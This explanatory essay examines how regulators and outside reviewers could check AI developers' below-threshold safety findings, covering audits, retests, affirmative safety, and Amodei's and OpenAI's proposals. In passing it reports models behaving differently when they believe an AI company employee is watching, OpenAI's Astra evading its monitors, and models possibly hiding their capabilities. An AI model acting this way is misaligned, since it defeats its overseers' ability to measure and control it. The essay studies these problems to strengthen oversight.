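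#### Auditing a random sample

A regulator could choose a few findings at random each year and examine the records behind them. Suppose a developer makes eight below-threshold findings a year, covering four dangers for each of two models, and each finding has a one-in-five chance of being audited. The developer would then have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of at least one audit each year.

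Any one finding would still have an 80 per cent chance of escaping an audit. Random audits are therefore better at discouraging habitual carelessness than at catching the one mistake that leads to disaster. The penalties would also need to be large enough for developers to care about the risk of an audit.

Auditors could also review the right finding and still miss the problem, as inspectors did at San Onofre. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that they mainly need access to people. An auditor able to interview the engineers who ran the tests might learn within an hour that the software kept crashing, which a summary of the scores wouldn't show.

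#### Asking a second team to get more out of the model

Project Zero's retest of Meta's cyber exercises showed how much a second team with better tools can change a result. A regulator could require such a retest for some findings and compare the scores. The developer's finding would lose most of its support if the second team did much better, and would become more credible if it did no better, though both teams could have missed the same technique.

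Another reason to use outside reviewers is that models may behave differently with AI company employees. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the models were told they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer and more critically when the person was presented as an AI company employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

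This suggests that testers should vary who they appear to be, which an outside team could do more naturally than the company's own staff, but it doesn't show that models hide dangerous skills from their developers. Chiodo would also sample the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Steinhardt replied that such sampling doesn't let people anticipate new problems, which is a serious limitation when the question is what a determined attacker could do.

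Developers have a fair security objection to handing over a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since a thief could do great damage with it. To reduce that risk, the second team could work on the developer's premises and computers. A harder objection to answer is that a small non-profit may be worse at drawing out a model's abilities than the company that built it. The developer could reduce this problem by giving the second team its best tools, so the team could start from the developer's results and try to beat them.

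#### More review as models come closer

A developer or regulator could set requirements in several stages instead of attaching heavy duties to one threshold. A clearly weak model might need only a short argument. A model much more capable than the last one outsiders had tested might have to be retested by a second team. A full safety case might be required once tests could no longer rule out the danger.

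Anthropic writes that, for AI research, it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding precautions, but its policy doesn't yet include any. Easier measurement matters as much as earlier action, because a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will also overestimate how far the model is from the danger threshold.

The early stages should therefore depend on things that outsiders can check without running the dangerous tests, such as computing power, general benchmark scores or the time since the last outside review. These measures are crude, so some safe models would get more scrutiny than they need, but that would add only a few weeks of work.

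Several stages would also reduce the temptation to read the evidence favourably and score just under a line. A developer gains much less by avoiding one more test than by avoiding a stage that could halt a product worth billions of dollars.

#### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies with high-risk AI systems should have to make the case that their activities keep risks below acceptable levels set by a regulator. The evidence could include how the model behaves, what happens inside it, how the company trained it, and whether the company has good security and emergency plans.

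Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave a 15 per cent chance that a model is above a dangerous threshold. The release goes ahead if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous before intervening, but it waits for better evidence or stronger safeguards if the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

Who has to provide the proof and how much proof is enough are separate questions. Critics who object that the rule would ban everything, because nobody can prove a negative, confuse the two. A regulator could ask for 90 per cent confidence for a moderate harm and 99.9 per cent for one that might kill thousands of people. Developers might be unable to meet the higher standard with an inability argument alone, but they could add safeguards to make up the difference.

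A more practical worry is that the regulator would become a bottleneck. It would need experts who could judge a long argument quickly, and officials might find refusal safer for their careers than approval. The rule could also burden small companies whose models pose little danger, and careful developers could lose ground to competitors in countries without such a rule. Limiting the rule to the largest developers would spare small companies but would not solve the problem of international competition.

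Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come fairly close to affirmative safety. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. A developer then couldn't excuse itself from making the argument by finding its own model below a threshold. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they don't compete to have the weakest. It doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, and under its own policy it still decides whether its models are below the research threshold that can trigger outside review.

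### Who would decide under Amodei's proposals?

Anthropic had already called for a larger government role in June 2026, when it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Under the accompanying framework, developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act (Anthropic, 2026).

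The duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American state laws. Because these criteria depend on size, not on evaluation results, a large developer couldn't escape the duties by concluding that its model was harmless.

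On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of frontier models. He called this an early outline.

Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to the proposals, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and safety requirements. It would block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements. Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, as a candidate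 for this role.

The developer would therefore lose the final say. But a power to block a model doesn't include a duty to certify that it is below a threshold. According to Hot Air, the government would block a model through "a defined administrative process", which would presumably produce reasons that people could examine and challenge. If the agency chose not to block a model, it might not have to write anything. The asymmetry would then move from the company to the government, unless the law required the agency to publish its reasons for letting a model through, as European environmental authorities must.

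The Decoder reports that Amodei had earlier cited the US aviation regulator as an example to follow, with AI systems having to pass a technical inspection before release. That analogy suggests certification, because an aircraft needs official approval before it can carry passengers. A law based on it would give stronger assurance that someone outside the company had checked a negative finding.

One risk of certification is that a company could use the certificate as a defence after an accident. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. A developer would then still have a reason to mention doubts that the agency missed.

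#### Are there thresholds to enforce?

Desai's other objection, in Business Standard, is that Amodei's plan for blocking models depends on capability thresholds, and Amodei concedes that the measures for them are still being developed. Until those measures exist, Desai says, nobody can enforce the blocking rule. This is a strong objection to blocking models automatically at a particular score, but a weaker one to mandatory testing that also lets the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Officials could judge that risk from several kinds of evidence, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already does.

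thezvi thinks the testing proposal lacks teeth. The main laboratories already test their models and use third parties, he notes, but a test has little force unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block is part of the answer. It would still matter who designed the tests and whether the agency could demand more when a developer's results looked suspiciously low.

#### Time and access for reviewers

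Amodei would also require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and reviewers could use that time. METR's investigation inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, so it would have fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, according to InfoCom. That is barely enough time for a short round of tests.

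The wait applies only if a model is "significantly more capable", which is also the test in Anthropic's policy for when a new model needs its own analysis. An agency could apply that test more reliably than a developer by using common benchmarks and comparing new models with a fixed earlier model.

Amodei suggests that the evaluators embedded in companies could come from the government or from licensed private organisations, with bank supervision as a model. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, but according to thezvi, the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, because they need to protect their intellectual property.

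Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they are checking. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. Pairing them with an outside reviewer who never worked in the building would keep some inside knowledge and some independence.

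Edwards and Chiodo also worried about Anthropic's right to redact what evaluators publish. Amodei had said that Anthropic couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected redactions to be a political and commercial matter. If a government agency received the full text, as the EU's AI Office generally does, the company would have less to gain from a convenient redaction.

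Some politicians consider the proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would still require below-threshold findings, because someone would have to decide that each model on the market was not too powerful to control. A mistaken finding would let through a system that the law was meant to stop.

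### Who would decide under OpenAI's standards?

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports.

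The proposal doesn't make anyone responsible for certifying that a model is below a threshold. According to InfoCom, OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Developers must demonstrate safeguards once a model is about to cross a threshold, so a developer that concludes its model won't cross one doesn't have to demonstrate any, as in OpenAI's existing framework.

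Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, so OpenAI may fill this gap later. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI had asked for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Common measurements would at least let outsiders compare developers' claims.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually occur, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

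This is a somewhat appealing way to decide which models need review. Testers can calculate perplexity directly from the model's probabilities, so they don't have to find the right prompt or give the model tools. They could also see a steady improvement long before a model could carry out an attack.

Perplexity is much less useful for showing that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch's reporting in InfoCom. GPT-4 Turbo would have had the same perplexity in both Project Zero set-ups, even though its scores were hugely different.

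Pachocki also says that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total log probability of −2,000. If the first model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the second divides it into 1,250, its perplexity is exp(1.6), or about 5.0. The second would look considerably better, although both predict the passage equally well. Testers could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a common set of texts that none of the models had seen in training.

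OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but it calculated the figures on its internal code, and third parties can't verify them. For the standard to support a below-threshold finding, an outside body would have to choose the texts, keep them secret and run the measurement itself.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Requiring good monitoring would address the problem OpenAI saw in Astra, which could evade its monitors when told to. But the developer would have to demonstrate good monitoring only once its model was about to cross the threshold, and a model that could evade its monitors might also hide how capable it was.
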